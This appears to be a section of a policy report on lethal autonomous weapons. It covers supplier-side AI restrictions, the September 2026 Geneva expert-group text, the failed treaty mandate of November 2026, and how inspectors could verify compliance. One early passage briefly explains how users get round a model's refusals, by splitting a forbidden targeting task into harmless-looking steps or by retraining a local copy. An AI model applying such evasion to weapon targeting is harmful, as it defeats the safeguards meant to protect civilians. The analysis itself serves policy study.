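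But a hosted model can still choose the area that a weapon searches for targets. The headquarters program might query it for areas free of civilians, and a relief agency planning a food delivery might send the same query. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests a day, and 50 of them help to select targets that nobody will check. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The supplier's staff would need to know what happened after each answer to tell the two groups apart, and only the armed forces can give them that information.

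A supplier can also train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. This works without anyone monitoring use, but a user can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, such as measuring a vehicle in one request and comparing the measurements with a list in another. A customer that holds its own copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Refusal can also be dangerous if, for example, the Lapwing depends on a model that refuses to label a track during an attack, because the missile could get through. A supplier that objects to such a use should say so before the weapon enters service.

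These measures don't affect models from other sources. A defence contractor could train its own image model for the Sandpiper or adapt one that anybody can download. Supplier restrictions therefore matter more for the large general models that armed forces use at headquarters than for the small ones in drones.

### What states agreed in September 2026

International rules could apply to every supplier and every armed force, but states have not agreed on any binding ones. The closest they have come is a text that the expert group in Geneva adopted on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It sets out "elements of an instrument", which states might later use to build a treaty or a political declaration. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous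 weapons* (2026).

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations under the law of war, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. Several delegations then described what had been lost. Their statements show where the agreed text departs from the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025:

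| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A "combination" of them "operating together" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Targets, time, area and number of attacks | States should limit all four | Measures for control remain, probably including some of these limits |
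| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Not among the losses that Brazil, Cuba, France and Mexico listed |
| Learning in the field | The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by machine learning | Absent, according to France |
| Unpredictable effects | A ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Not recognised, according to Brazil |
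| Manufacture and transfer | States must not make or transfer systems that nobody can use lawfully | The chair removed this paragraph |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | No agreement, according to France and the United States |

The limits on time and area probably stayed in the text because the chair tied the measures for control to earlier agreed language. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 3 September that part of the paragraph on these measures was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had called for limits on target types, duration, area and scale. But Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, so the new wording may be weaker.

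The chair took out the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

Brazil also complained that the final text no longer refers to reliability, predictability or traceability, and said that every earlier version had. But the December draft contains none of those words. The July 2026 draft did, and in August the ICRC (2026) defended the paragraph containing them, along with the prohibitions.

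The lack of a limit on learning seriously weakens safety, because earlier tests and legal reviews would not cover a Sandpiper that retrained itself between attacks. States would still have to be able to understand the drone's anticipated effects, a requirement that the chair said underpins the measures on risk. A strict government could interpret that requirement as ruling out such a drone, but a less strict one could still allow it.

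One change, to the paragraph on legal reviews, may have strengthened the text. In the December version, states "should" conduct these reviews, and Acheson records criticism of this wording as too weak. By the evening of the adoption, Turkey was describing the paragraph as one of several that used "must".

### Capability, not purpose

The agreed text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the group understood this description to depend on whether a system can do these things, not on what its makers built it for or what it mainly does. The group had considered a test based on purpose but did not adopt one.

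This prevents manufacturers from avoiding the rules by describing a weapon differently. The Sandpiper and the Lapwing are both covered because both can attack without a human, even if the manufacturer calls the Sandpiper a reconnaissance drone that can also attack, or the Lapwing a manual system with an automatic mode for emergencies. The version of the Sandpiper that needs approval may be covered too, if the approval step is only a setting that a technician can switch off.

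The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A system is still covered if people name only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack. So a Sandpiper looking for any howitzer in its box is an autonomous weapon, but one that attacks only the four howitzers its crew has found on a hillside may not be. American policy draws much the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

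Earlier wording would have covered more. The version that the group provisionally agreed in November 2024 referred to systems that "identify and/or select" and engage a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Using the letters from the dispute over "identify",

I ∩ S ∩ E ⊆ (I ∪ S) ∩ E

so the agreed wording, which requires all three functions, covers no more than the 2024 wording did. In practice the two may hardly differ if identifying means recognising.

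The new phrase "operating together", by contrast, could widen what counts as part of a weapon system. Under the old wording, a component counted only if it was functionally integrated with the weapon. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted. The chair thought the new phrase had the same meaning, but the article casts doubt on this, because parts of a network can operate together without anyone having designed them as one system. Read literally, the new text could cover a component just because it can contribute to an attack, and such components might then need a legal review.

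A hazard analyst would welcome a review of tools such as the headquarters program that chooses the Sandpiper's search box. But a rule that covers every sensor in a national network may be impossible to apply, and governments would probably interpret it narrowly.

The chair's explanation is also not part of the text. Colombia wants future work to build on it, while Turkey considers the whole characterisation descriptive and open to change.

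### "Control and human judgement"

The word "human" can apply to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only to "judgement" in "control and human judgement". A government could therefore argue that the second wording lets software exercise control, as long as a person supplies some judgement. The US military already takes this approach to software safety, where a "control entity" can be a person or a program.

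Delegations interpreted the new phrase differently. Italy said that people exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Turkey said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. The United States praised the paragraphs as a critical advance, and Mexico wanted a clearer definition. By then, the draft no longer included the word "meaningful", which campaigners had promoted for years. For the final session, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event on the "retreat" from that word.

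The order of the words could matter a good deal for the Sandpiper without a radio link. The crew exercised judgement before launch and the area monitor controls the drone throughout the flight, so its owner could claim to have met both requirements of the new phrase. Critics could reply under the old phrase that no human controls the drone once it is in the air.

### The review conference of November 2026

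The expert group's report went to a review conference of the convention's member states, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, including 66 members of the convention. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

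*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for negotiations. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

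The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that 163 states support. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. A Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), says the expert group will instead continue to draft a text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

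Russia had explained its position at the preparatory meeting in September. It holds that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and expects such weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that takes, which would make a rule requiring human control hard for a state to break.

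The United States argued at the same meeting that the experts needed more time, particularly to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Both questions do need work, and the retraining problem shows that the second is hard. But negotiators could have worked on them while drafting a treaty, as New Zealand suggested.

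Turkey joined the consensus on the elements but insisted that they are not a step towards a binding instrument. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want the word "must" to impose the protocol's duties on it indirectly. It also stated that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

Austria takes the opposite view. It complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the questions the experts had left open. It fears that states will otherwise develop a patchwork of national rules and interpretations that undermines international law.

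The ICRC's president has joined the UN Secretary-General in calling on states to conclude negotiations. The ICRC considers a sound characterisation the foundation for every other provision, so in August it urged states not to weaken or narrow the characterisation. Human Rights Watch judged the September text incomplete but good enough to start from (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

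States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore made the main argument against this in September, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that can develop and operate these weapons. The mine treaty gives this argument some support. The United States and Russia never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. But if states wait for Russia's consent, they may never get a treaty.

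### What an inspector could verify

A treaty or declaration would have little effect if nobody could tell which states were complying. The December draft relied on each state to investigate its own incidents and share practices voluntarily, and gave outside inspectors no role. Even if states admitted inspectors, many would object, as Turkey has, to handing over source code or training data. It is therefore useful to ask what inspectors could learn without either.

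| Element | Possible check | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to attack without a human | Look for a radio link, and jam it during a trial | A great deal if the weapon attacks anyway, but a hidden automatic mode could stay hidden |
| Time and area | Measure the battery and the top speed | The most the weapon could do, not the limit in its software |
| Target types | Run trials with mock targets | How it behaves with the profile loaded that day |
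| Number of attacks | Count the interceptors on the launcher | A maximum only |
| No learning in the field | Compare the model file before and after use | Whether the file has changed |
| Deactivation | Order a sample of weapons to stop | How often the order works in trial conditions |
| Legal review | Ask for proof that it took place | That it took place, though the reasoning would probably be secret |
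| Control and human judgement | Examine screens, training and decision times | Whether people had time to judge, not whether they did |

Physical limits are much easier to verify than software limits. At 30 metres a second, a Sandpiper with a 20-minute battery can fly at most 36 kilometres. A software timer might impose the same limit on a drone with a 90-minute battery, but its owner could remove the timer after the inspection. States that want verifiable limits on time and area would do better to agree to limit battery and fuel capacity.

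A ban on learning in the field would be among the easiest rules to check. A standard program can turn a model file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. An inspector could record the hash before an exercise and check afterwards that it had not changed, without seeing how the model works. It is unfortunate that states dropped this limit, because inspectors could have checked compliance without exposing the secrets that Turkey wants to protect. They would still need assurance that the drone actually used that file.

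Inspectors would also have to choose the weapons themselves. If 5% of a large stock breaks the rules and the inspector picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 59 drones, it rises to 95%. These figures assume that the violation is present on the day of the inspection. If a technician can load a forbidden target profile in a minute, the whole stock may comply during the inspection and be in breach the next morning.

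Human judgement is the hardest element to verify, but an inspector could expose the worst cases. If an officer approved 180 targets in an hour, the inspector could conclude from the logs that the review was superficial, without seeing the source code. The state would have to keep such logs and let outsiders read them, but armed forces guard the records of their attacks at least as closely as their software.
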